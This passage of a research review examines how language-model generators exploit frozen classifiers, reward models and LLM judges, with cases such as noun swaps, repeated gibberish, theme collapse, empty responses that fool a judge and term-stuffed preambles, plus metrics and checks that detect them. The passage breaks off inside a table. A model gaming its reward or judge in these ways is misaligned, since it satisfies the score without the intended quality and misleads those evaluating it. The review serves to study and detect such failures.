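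Soubki and colleagues mainly study traits that spread even though the reward is correct. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from a user in each question and a reward that depended only on the right answer. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation when at least half of the training hints were right, but not when 25% or fewer were. Each question had four options, so a hint that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess, and the model gained nothing by following it. Soubki and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the reward contained no loophole. Their result means that even a perfect style classifier would not rule out every unwanted habit in a generator.

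Whether an error can grow also depends on its pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used as rewards for language models, distinguishes random from systematic errors. Among outputs of equal true quality, random errors occur regardless of what the output looks like, while systematic errors depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A generator can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

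Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. If the checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of the bad outputs and rejects a share ρ⁻ of the good ones, the signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With both rates at 10%, four fifths of the signal remains, and it still favors good outputs. In the Sudoku data, only about 0.1% of the invalid grids were mislabeled, a hundredth of that rate, but those grids shared a feature that the generator could reliably reproduce.

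In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) found that systematically rejecting correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Systematically accepting wrong answers was more dangerous, with results ranging from a plateau below the achievable performance to complete collapse. A style classifier that accepts any sentence containing the common word "game" as negative makes the second kind of error.

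Egashira and colleagues also planted their errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues for studying errors that arose naturally in a test suite already in use, and for locating them before training begins. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length, formatting and agreement with the user as known natural correlates of rewards learned from human preferences.

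### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now apply this observation, Goodhart's law, to almost any measure that becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. Some of the cases above fit these categories better than others.

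The regressional variant needs only an imperfect measure. If the measure equals the true goal plus random noise, choosing the highest measured values also selects for noise, so the true values will be lower than the measured ones, though usually still better than average. The Sudoku generator did much worse than this variant would predict, producing a smaller share of valid grids than plain imitation did. Labeling errors are a form of noise, but these were not random with respect to the grid, because they occurred only in grids with a final 7.

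Later work makes this difference in severity more precise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed, the law holds only in a very weak form. If very large gaps are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the goal can decline among the highest values of the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the law "strong" when the expected goal falls as the measure rises. The Sudoku runs resemble this strong form, but such theorems often assume unbounded values, and a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1.

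Gaps in coverage correspond to the extremal variant, in which optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as optimization becomes stronger.

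Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, a model that was only approximately right becomes inaccurate outside the region where it was fitted. The grids ending in digits other than 1 are an example, because the same Sudoku rules held for them but the classifier had not learned to apply those rules there. In the second, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes. This better describes the two-token summaries, since faithfulness is a reasonable sign of a good summary only if the summary has some content.

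With the word "game", the failure is causal. Real Amazon sentences containing the word are almost all negative, because the product a customer bought influences both whether the word appears and what the customer thinks. Adding the word to an oven review changes neither the product nor the customer's opinion, so the correlation is reliable for selecting existing sentences but useless for writing new ones. The closest pattern Manheim and Garrabrant describe is metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly without affecting what it was supposed to track.

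"Game" could also go in the adversarial category, which covers failures caused by an agent other than the one who chose the measure. One type is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An incentive leads the agent to change some cause of the measure that the designers had overlooked or treated as constant, as a generator does when it changes the product under review. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for models that actively manipulate the measure, and describes the models in its own experiments as too weak for that. Its example of the causal variant is a reward model that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long. The noun swap is causal by this usage, and that label seems better because the explanation needs no assumption about the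 generator beyond its training on the reward.

Adding grids with other final digits would fill the gap in the Sudoku classifier's training data, but adding another half million Amazon reviews wouldn't remove the link between "game" and complaints, because the new reviews would contain it too.

### How well does accuracy predict the result?

A classifier's accuracy does give some indication of how well it will work as a training target. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the imperfect model's accuracy with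 how much of the possible improvement in the true score a language model achieved when optimized for the imperfect one.

The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of several answers. It was 0.61 for PPO, which changes the model. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The lower figure for PPO fits this section's argument, since training can move further from ordinary text than picking among ordinary answers can. However, the labels were reversed at random, so the experiment gives little evidence about errors with a single easy trigger.

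*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives more support to accuracy as a predictor of results. Scores on it strongly predicted the results of best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same base model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that accuracy on other text can mislead when that text differs substantially from what the model in training produces. However, when Wen and colleagues drew the test answers from the language model they were about to optimize, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome of training did not consistently improve. The quality of the test answers had more influence. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test was to tell very good answers from middling ones. This is plausible because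 a generator under strong optimization spends most of its training producing outputs that already score well.

Razin and colleagues show that even an accurate reward model can train a generator slowly, because accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks outputs correctly, while training also depends on how far apart their scores are. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 ranks them perfectly but provides almost no signal. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in the rewards for the generator's initial outputs, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times larger. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true one, because the imperfect reward separated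 the outputs more clearly.

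## Does the failure also appear in open-ended text and with today's models?

A content-word swap, such as "oven" becoming "game", is easy to recognize because the source sentence shows what the generator replaced. A generator that writes freely, from a short prompt or from nothing, has no source sentence to alter. Designers therefore can't use the usual content reward, which scores how closely the output resembles the source.

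Exploits therefore tend to look different in open-ended text. The output may be readable but keep returning to the same subject or stock phrases whatever the prompt, or it may turn into gibberish. Both kinds of output can earn a nearly perfect score.

### Gibberish that scored as praise

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive tone. The model read 32 to 64 tokens of a passage and added 24 more. Its reward came from a fixed classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews.

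The reward was the classifier's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the text is positive. Log odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, so the generator still gains from raising p when the classifier is already confident. Raising p from 99% to 99.97% adds about 3.5 to this reward, but would add only 0.01 to the logarithm of p, the reward that Liu and colleagues used.

A KL penalty normally kept the model close to ordinary text. Without it, the model continued a love story, a quarrel about clothes and a conversation about an exploded aircraft with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score was about +8, or a 99.97% probability of being positive, although such strings were very unlike the reviews it was trained on.

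Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for varied output. The continuations then differed from one another but were still gibberish, and nearly all of them contained "Love this ride". The average score was again about +8.

With the penalty, the classifier-trained model wrote proper sentences. As the researchers let it move further from ordinary text, its reward rose and its samples became less natural.

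The researchers compared this model with one whose reward model had learned from 5,000 human choices. For each choice, labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. In a test on 1,024 passages, with three labelers per comparison, the majority preferred the human-trained model 77% of the time.

The printed samples suggest a reason. One passage ends with a woman called Ailia rising to her feet "as calmly as possible", and the classifier-trained model continues, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The continuation is positive and grammatical, but it sounds more like a customer's review than a line from a novel.

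The 77% reflects more than reward gaming, though. The classifier had learned to recognize praise in product reviews, while the labelers were judging happiness in fiction, so the human-trained model would probably have had an advantage even if neither model had exploited its reward. The human-trained model also learned from workers at the same labeling company that judged the test. Ziegler and colleagues warn that success with such judges shows that a model fits the judges' choices, but not that those choices capture what the designers care about.

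Seven of the human-trained model's nine printed continuations mention a smile, compared with two from the classifier-trained model and none from the original model. Adding a smile is a reasonable way to make a scene happier, so this is at most a mild collapse onto a theme.

### Every story leads to a wedding

A more extreme case is known only from a second-hand account. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly trained a GPT model too hard, by accident, against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories then turned into descriptions of wedding parties whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

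One explanation is that the reward model predicted sentiment poorly and was much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If so, a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation no matter how the story began. Weddings are happy occasions, so associating them with positive sentiment is sound, as it was for the stray "great" at the front of the Yelp reviews. The error is ranking weddings above every other happy event.

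The reward also scored each story separately, so there was no added penalty for writing about a thousand weddings instead of one. Theme collapse is harder to notice than gibberish because a single story may seem fine, and the pattern only appears across many prompts. This anecdote can illustrate the outcome, but it can't establish its cause or how often it happens.

### One-star reviews that never end

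In a controlled experiment from October 2026, Gromadskii, Li and colleagues, in *IDRF*, tested a frozen classifier in open-ended text. They used a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a fixed number of steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained it on Amazon reviews of fashion products, then for another 10,000 updates to maximize the log-probability that a frozen BERT classifier assigned to a one-star rating. The generator had no source sentence or prompt.

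They ran this training once with the reward alone and once with a regularizer that serves the same purpose as a KL penalty. The table shows the results for 1,000 reviews from each source. The last column compares the average changes that each set of texts would produce in GPT-2's parameters, so two samples of the same kind of text should score about zero.

| Reviews | Log-probability of one star | Perplexity | Average length in tokens | Share that ended | Distance from real one-star reviews |
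|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real one-star reviews | −0.950 | 53.3 | 32.2 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Original generator | −5.070 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 100% | 2.45 |
| Reward alone | −0.008 | 76.9 | 126.8 | 9.4% | 28.81 |
| Reward and regularizer | −0.044 | 65.4 | 44.1 | 100% | 10.86 |

When the generator was trained with the reward alone, 906 of the 1,000 reviews never reached an end marker and ran on to the limit of 127 tokens. One begins "Total junk this this trash is junk!!!!!" and continues in the same way. In the typical review, 66% of the words repeated an earlier word, compared with 9% in real one-star reviews. Length can hardly explain so large a difference, although longer texts do repeat more words. The failure did not show up in perplexity, which was lower than for the original generator.

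The output is partly a theme collapse and partly gibberish. Its grammar breaks down, but a reader would still agree that the writer hates the product. The classifier therefore labeled the sentiment correctly, and the text fails at what the reward left out, such as naming a product, describing a fault and ending the text.

Real one-star reviews have an average log-probability of −0.950, or a probability of about 39%, while the output of the reward-only run corresponds to about 99%. Real one-star reviews are evidently not the text that the classifier scores highest for one star, so a generator trained to maximize this score has to become more extreme than the reviews it should resemble, even before its grammar breaks down.

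The regularized run shows this too, although the regularizer prevented the collapse and reduced the drift. Its reviews all ended, and the printed ones describe particular problems, such as a zipper that broke on first use. But their score corresponds to a probability of about 96%, also far above that of real reviews. They are further from real one-star reviews than the original generator's output, even though nobody had trained that generator to write negative reviews.

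Gromadskii and colleagues trained each version only once, and they were presenting the regularizer as their own method, so the reward-only run served mainly as a contrast. They leave larger models to future work. They also found a similar failure in DNA design, where reward-only training raised the sequences' predicted activity but removed thymine, one of the four bases, from more than 99% of them.

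### Larger models trained on style scores

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) used GRPO to train a story writer with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained its style judge beforehand on 100,000 pairs of passages, so the judge works much like a frozen classifier. The same judge also produced the published style scores, which the paper presents as a stable alternative to subjective human voting.

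The imitations of Jane Austen scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.52 for GPT-oss-120B, a much larger open model without this training. A score of 1 is the similarity that only a quarter of pairs of real passages by the same author exceed. The average imitation was therefore closer to its reference passage than the two passages in most such pairs are to each other.

Such a score could reflect excellent imitation or features that the judge overvalues, and the judge's score can't be used to tell which. The paper acknowledges that the judge may still respond to shared words and meanings, because it began as a model for finding texts on similar subjects. The paper also warns that training on only 50 plots may encourage the generator to repeat structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings. That would be a form of theme collapse, but the paper gives no figure for it.

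The researchers considered reward hacking when they chose the judge, and preferred one that rarely gave high scores to passages by different authors. But they tested this on existing passages, not on the output of a generator trained to raise the score. They also chose a very weak KL penalty, partly because weaker penalties gave higher rewards, and a weak penalty leaves the generator more room to exploit the judge.

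Gu and colleagues' 2026 system rewrites existing texts, so it has a source to preserve. It adjusts a text's sentiment on a scale from one to five stars, or its difficulty on four levels. The main reward for sentiment comes from DistilBERT, a small pretrained classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned on labeled reviews. The main reward for difficulty comes from the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses only counts of words, sentences and syllables, so it cannot change during training.

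Part of the training signal rewards typical vocabulary regardless of what the words mean. If reviewers often gave a product one star, its name could count as one-star vocabulary. The same kind of correlation produced the word "game", although Gu and colleagues report no such swap.

The paper's checks don't rule out this failure, because they rely largely on the same scores as the training. The main measure of success is the sum of the style rewards. A chart labeled "factual consistency" shows which sentiment DistilBERT predicts for the rewrites, so it doesn't test whether they preserve the facts. Another chart shows that the output uses typical words about as often as human texts of the same difficulty do, which is close to what the vocabulary reward encourages.

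Still, the sentiment results do not look like severe gaming of the classifier. PPO raised the combined style score only from 0.43 to 0.45, and the overlap with the source text increased slightly. The generator had already learned from GPT-4o-mini's rewrites and may have had little room to improve.

One printed example does change the content slightly. When the system made a restaurant review more difficult, the advice to order a pitcher of beer became advice to "reserve a pitcher of lager". "Lager" has one more syllable than "beer", which moves the Flesch score toward greater difficulty, but the source did not specify the kind of beer. A single example cannot show whether the reward caused the change or the generator had learned it from GPT-4o-mini.

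Some designers now plan for gibberish. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) rewards a speech model for an expressive style but sets the reward to zero if a speech recognizer finds too many errors in the words. The stated aim is to prevent "expressive gibberish".

### A chatbot that says goodbye

The closest modern counterpart of "game" is the word "bye". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on a model's predictions of whether users would react to a message with a heart. Users often left a heart when ending a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

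After training, the chatbot said "bye" more often. The word appeared in 0.72% of messages from the original model, 2% from a moderately trained version and 2.8% from the version trained hardest on hearts. In one conversation, the chatbot said "bye" in every turn. The trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

As with "game", using the word "bye" doesn't produce what it usually accompanies. The correlation was only a factor of two, far weaker than the one on Amazon, but it was enough to roughly quadruple the use of "bye". More than 97% of the messages still did not contain the word, so the chatbot was far from collapsing completely.

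### Language models as judges

Many designers now replace the classifier with a large language model that scores each output according to written instructions. Such a judge needs no labeled product reviews, so it is less likely to treat "game" as a complaint, but it can still have biases of its own.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the judge's score into three parts:

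J = r + B + ε

Here r is the output's true quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (such as favoring long or flattering answers), and ε is random noise. The paper defines reward hacking as training that increases B instead of r. B and ε correspond to the systematic and random errors discussed above.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across an extreme case while training a model to answer questions. Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, judged each answer by comparing it with a correct reference answer. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and produced only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting.

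The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and stock openings. On questions from several subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them about half the time. GPT-4o accepted about 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. But on another set of questions, o1 accepted one of the ten responses 11% of the time.

Size alone did not protect a judge, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9% of the empty responses. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Further training on 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers did help, and the judges then accepted almost none of the ten responses. However, rejecting ten fixed responses is easier than withstanding a training run in which a generator is optimized against the judge.

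These questions had correct answers, and the judge also had the solution to compare with. A judge of style usually has no such reference. An overused phrase in an otherwise good story is also harder to screen out than an empty response, which a length check can easily catch.

Other recent exploits of language-model judges are milder. *RLAR* (2026) found that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than models that had learned partly from fixed rules. This is evidence of a bias in the judge, but longer answers aren't necessarily worse.

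Story writing is closer to style transfer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write stories using its own verification of them as the training signal. Its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray symbols appeared in the text, including midway through an otherwise ordinary opening about a small-town reporter. The alternative method the paper proposes lowered the score to 7.5, so training on a model's judgments does not always make text more repetitive.

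A system can exploit a judge's preference for certain words without changing the generator's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that improved another model's instructions by trial and error. A language-model judge scored the model's explanations of its answers and gave heavy weight to certain technical terms. The system changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The scores went up even though the preamble added no meaning.

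The researchers tuned a judge on 15 software directories until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 software repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. Even before anyone optimizes against a judge, it can be far more accurate on the examples used to tune it than on others.

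## Can the usual evaluation scores reveal it?

Transfer accuracy reveals when a generator merely copies its input, because a copied sentence usually keeps its old label. It does not reveal content-word swaps if the evaluation classifier has learned the same mistaken association between content words and labels as the training classifier, as happens on the Amazon dataset.

BLEU and embedding similarity between output and source expose a generator that ignores its source, such as one that returns the same glowing review for every input. But small edits barely change these scores, which can even be higher for a worse edit. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one" scored 88.0 on BLEU and 94.6 on similarity, while their final model's more sensible "just a great patty cooked like a home one" scored only 70.7 and 88.5. BLEU against human rewrites can also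 be higher when the generator changes nothing. On Amazon, the unchanged source sentences scored 40.0, while the best system scored 30.1.

Perplexity should rise when a word doesn't fit its sentence, but it averages over all the words. Suppose a language model finds "game" a hundred times less likely than "oven" in the 12-word sentence about beef bolognese. If nothing else changes, the perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/12), or about 1.5. The Yelp generator that put a sentiment word at the front had a perplexity of 353, compared with 292 for the final model. The difference was in the expected direction, but 353 would not have looked suspicious because earlier systems ranged from 269 to 439. Both models had a BLEU score of 20.7 against human rewrites. Perplexity can also be lower for the worse text, as it was for the endless one-star reviews.

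All of these scores are also computed separately for each output, so their averages don't reveal a habit such as writing "game" in every second rewrite.

### A baseline that transfers nothing

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed how 23 style-transfer papers evaluated their systems. Fifteen used word-overlap measures such as BLEU to check whether the output kept the input's meaning. Only ten measured fluency, nine of them by perplexity. Five combined the scores into a single number, and only three of those did so sentence by sentence.

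The order matters because a system can do well on different requirements in different sentences. To show this, Krishna and colleagues built a baseline that never rewrites anything. On the formality corpus, it copies the source 40% of the time and otherwise returns a random sentence in the target style. The copies keep the meaning but lack the target style, and the random sentences have an unrelated meaning. Both are fluent because people wrote them.

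The table compares this baseline with two real systems: UNMT, which adapts unsupervised machine translation, and DLSM, a deep latent sequence model. Accuracy comes from a style classifier, similarity from a comparison with human rewrites, and fluency from a classifier trained on grammaticality judgments.

| System | Accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of the three averages | Sentence-level score J |
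|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

By the geometric mean, the baseline beats both systems. The last column uses the replacement that Krishna and colleagues proposed:

J = (1/N) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

The sum runs over the N test sentences. ACC(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns the target style to the rewrite of sentence x and 0 otherwise, FL(x) is 1 if the rewrite passes the fluency classifier and 0 otherwise, and SIM(x) is the similarity. A rewrite that fails either classifier therefore adds nothing to the sum.

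Multiplying the three averages in each row gives nearly equal scores of 20.4 for the baseline, 20.2 for UNMT and 20.0 for DLSM. Multiplying the three scores for each sentence before averaging reduces the baseline's result by almost two thirds but barely changes those of the two real systems, because they more often meet all three requirements in the same sentence.

Even so, the real systems performed poorly. Krishna and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 150 rewrites per system. The workers accepted only 22.7% of UNMT's formality rewrites and 24.0% of DLSM's as paraphrases of the source, even though ungrammatical paraphrases counted. The researchers were promoting a rival system trained using paraphrases, but this does not affect the baseline result, which anyone can check by arithmetic.

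### A swap that passes all three tests

The sentence-level formula reveals a system whose outputs each fail at least one test, but a content-word swap can pass all of them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, their exploiting generator had to make the Amazon review "this one does the job i need it for" negative. It wrote "this game does the job i need it for", and the classifier gave this a high score. The new sentence is grammatical and makes sense, but it is still positive.

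ACC and FL are then both 1. To estimate SIM roughly, assume that all word vectors have the same length and that different words have orthogonal vectors. The swap keeps eight of the nine words, so its cosine with the source is 8/9, and the sentence contributes 0.89 to the sum. A genuine rewrite, "this one does not do the job i need it for", would contribute 0.90. Comparing the swap with this rewrite instead of the source lowers its similarity only to 0.80. Real word vectors would give different numbers, but changing one noun in nine words would probably still lower SIM only slightly.

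The formula is more likely to catch the stray "great" at the front of a sentence, because it usually breaks the grammar and can reduce FL to 0.

*A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) tested whether similarity scores detect small content errors. It paired a rewrite that changes the style strongly but keeps the content with one that stays close to the source's wording but contains a deliberate error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faulty positive version has the Chinese president enjoying lunches "with the Brazilian first lady".

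They then computed the correlation between each measure and human ratings of content preservation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the outputs of ordinary style-transfer systems, BLEU averaged 0.57 and BERTScore, which compares word vectors that depend on context, averaged 0.69. On the new pairs, BLEU fell to −0.17 and BERTScore to 0.11. On the 50 sentiment samples, BLEU's correlation was −0.82, so it usually scored the rewrite that people rated lower above the other.

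The figures are negative partly because of the test's design, in which the faulty rewrites always stay closer to the source's wording. This worst case matters here because a generator trained to change labels with few edits moves toward such rewrites. Pauli and colleagues also show that earlier validation looked reassuring because, in ordinary system output, the rewrites that keep the content tend to be the ones that resemble the source.

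### Where people disagree with the scores

Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 100 Amazon rewrites from each of three systems, with three workers per rewrite. The style and content ratings run from 1 to 3.

| System | Transfer accuracy (fastText) | Human rating of style | Human rating of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag&Gen | 79.9% | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| Liu and colleagues' final model | 62.2% | 2.09 | 2.10 |
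| B-GST | 60.3% | 2.04 | 1.77 |

The classifier scored Tag&Gen almost 18 points higher than the final model, but people rated Tag&Gen's style change the lowest of the three models. On Yelp, the classifier scored the final model at 94.2% and B-GST at 86.0%, but people gave both the same style rating, 2.42.

On Amazon, the human ratings of style differ only slightly. The paper reports a significance test only for the mean of all the ratings, in which its own model came first. The results therefore don't establish that Tag&Gen was worse at changing sentiment, but they don't support its large lead in accuracy either. Nobody rated the generator that wrote "game" 291 times, so we don't know how much lower people would have scored it.

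### Checks that catch the swap

Counting words is the easiest check. It divides each word's count in the outputs by its count in human rewrites of the same sentences, adding one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, and sorts the vocabulary by the result. For rewrites of the positive Amazon reviews, "game" scores 292/2, or 146. Nobody has to suspect a word beforehand. Legitimate style words will also rank high, so a person has to read the list, and the check could miss a generator that inserts a different product name each time. If there are no human rewrites, the source sentences can be used instead.

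Deleting a suspicious word and scoring the sentence again shows whether the classifier's label depended on that word. Liu and colleagues exposed the stray first words on Yelp this way. For a noun swap, restoring the original noun is a cleaner test, because deleting "game" leaves a broken sentence. If restoring "oven" returns the label to positive, the swapped noun was responsible. Running the same test on human rewrites shows how often the label changes when no generator is exploiting the classifier.

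A third check is to score human rewrites with the same classifier. On the Amazon data, the classifier accepted fewer than half of them, which was a reason to doubt any system that scored far higher. On formality, the classifier that Krishna and colleagues used accepted 93.3% of human rewrites, so a high score there is easier to believe.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison into a score for detoxification, which means rewriting toxic sentences in neutral language. A rewrite gets zero if the classifier rates it more toxic than the source, and full marks if the classifier rates it at least as neutral as a human rewrite. The score agreed with human judgments better than the classifier's plain probability did in eight of nine languages. But a rewrite that exploits the classifier would also get full marks, so designers still need to compare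 the human and machine accuracies.

Using a second classifier helps most if it learned from different data, since even BERT only reduced the exploiting generator's lead on Amazon.

A change of evaluator had a milder effect in a 2025 detoxification contest covering 15 languages. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes a system that wrote three candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest contest score, a product of style, similarity and fluency. The system came first both on the languages with human-written training pairs and on those without. The organizers then replaced the style and similarity measures with a language model they had trained on human preferences, and the system fell to third in both groups, behind the human rewrites, which were ranked as an entry, and one rival system. Selecting candidates by the contest score may have contributed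 to the drop, but the new measure may also simply have rewarded other qualities.

Finally, someone should read the outputs. If half the rewrites contain a swap, the chance that ten random samples contain none is about 0.1%. Rarer problems take more reading: if 2.8% of outputs have one, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 6% of the time. Dang and D'Elia read 150 pairs in each language and found that roughly 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless. Their low average score for Amharic, 0.446, could not have shown what was wrong.

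### Language models as evaluators

Large language models are an obvious substitute for human readers. On the pairs with deliberate errors, Pauli and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, an open model, the source, the requested style and the rewrite, and asked it to rate content preservation. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.82, and at 0.80 on the sentiment pairs where BLEU did worst. An evaluator given the requested style can allow that change and penalize others, which a plain similarity score can't do. These correlations are the best available evidence that such a model would detect "oven" becoming "game", although the errors came from people and GPT-4o-mini, not from a generator trained against a classifier.

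On ordinary rewrites, the advantage depends on which quality is being judged. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of rewrites in English, Hindi and Bengali. For English sentiment transfer, GPT-4's style ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's, against 0.51 for classifier accuracy. For fluency, the correlations were 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for perplexity. For content, GPT-4 did worse than plain embedding similarity, at 0.42 against 0.54. The choice of model also matters, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.16 on style.

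Protasov and colleagues found a similar split between measures in detoxification. Language models usually agreed with people better than the other measures on toxicity and often on fluency, while an embedding-based score was better on content in six of nine languages. The older standard for the task, a sentence-level product like J, agreed with people least in every language. Multiplying scores sentence by sentence doesn't help much if one of them measures the wrong thing, and this product measured fluency by character overlap with a human rewrite, which had almost no relation to human fluency ratings in five of the languages.

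Newer models judge sentiment very well. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human consensus on 99% of 100 generated texts for sentiment, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. On formality, it agreed on 99% of the texts labeled formal but only 55% of those labeled informal. An average can hide such a bias, which a generator trained against this judge could exploit. The two human annotators also found fluency hard to judge, agreeing with each other on only 66% of the texts.

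Some of the highest correlations come from comparing averages. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.864 between a language-model judge's style scores and people's, after averaging the scores for each combination of five models and four styles. That supports using the judge to rank systems, but provides little evidence about whether it would catch a particular bad rewrite.

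Judging an individual author's style is harder than judging sentiment. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a reference text and asked which of two others was closer in style. It was right 96% of the time when the wrong choice was a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a blog post, and 81% when both were the same kind but by different authors. When a language model had written both candidates, only one of them with a sample of the author's style, GPT-4.1 picked that one just 68% of the time. BLEU's accuracy was 63%, a difference small enough to be chance. Evaluators of rewriters also have to judge model-written text, but the "right" answers in this last test are less certain because the model may not always have captured the author's style.

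Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected human ratings of rewrites in ten languages and tested 32 automatic measures against them. Of these measures, language models correlated most strongly with the human ratings. But once the researchers fitted each measure to the human rating scale, simple measures based on word overlap or embeddings predicted held-out style ratings at least as well as the strongest language models. No measure did well in every language and on every quality, but combinations of measures did about twice as well on style as the best single measure.

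## Do rewards for preserving content stop it?

Most style-transfer systems add a content reward to the classifier reward to keep the output close to its source, but this did not prevent the noun swaps on Amazon. Liu and colleagues' generator learned to write "game" even though its reward gave a similarity score a weight of 20 and the classifier a weight of 2.

Designers usually reward word overlap with the source, embedding similarity to it, or a second model's ability to recover it. A generator can satisfy each of these rewards without preserving the meaning.

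### Word overlap

When BLEU is the content reward, only a copy of the source gets a perfect score, and good rewrites can score very low. Human rewrites scored just 22.5 BLEU against their sources on Yelp and 21.5 on the formality corpus. A generator trained on BLEU therefore learns to edit less than a person would, and to edit where the change breaks up the fewest word sequences shared with the source.

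The start of the sentence is the best place for this. Putting a new word before a source of n tokens (here words and punctuation marks) leaves every sequence in the source intact. The shares of matching sequences of one to four tokens are then n/(n + 1), (n − 1)/n, (n − 2)/(n − 1) and (n − 3)/(n − 2). BLEU is their geometric mean, which simplifies to

((n − 3)/(n + 1))^(1/4)

For the 12 tokens of "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress.", this gives 0.912. Liu and colleagues report the same score, 91.2, for the output that puts "great" in front of this sentence. In their table, the genuine edit, "this was my best stop in looking for a wedding dress", scores 64.8. The standard formula gives about 73 for that edit as printed, so they may have scored a slightly different sentence, but the genuine edit scores lower either way.

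To measure the effect on training, Liu and colleagues trained a version of their final Yelp model with BLEU as the content reward instead of SIM, their embedding similarity score.

| Content reward | Transfer accuracy | Perplexity | BLEU with source | SIM with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
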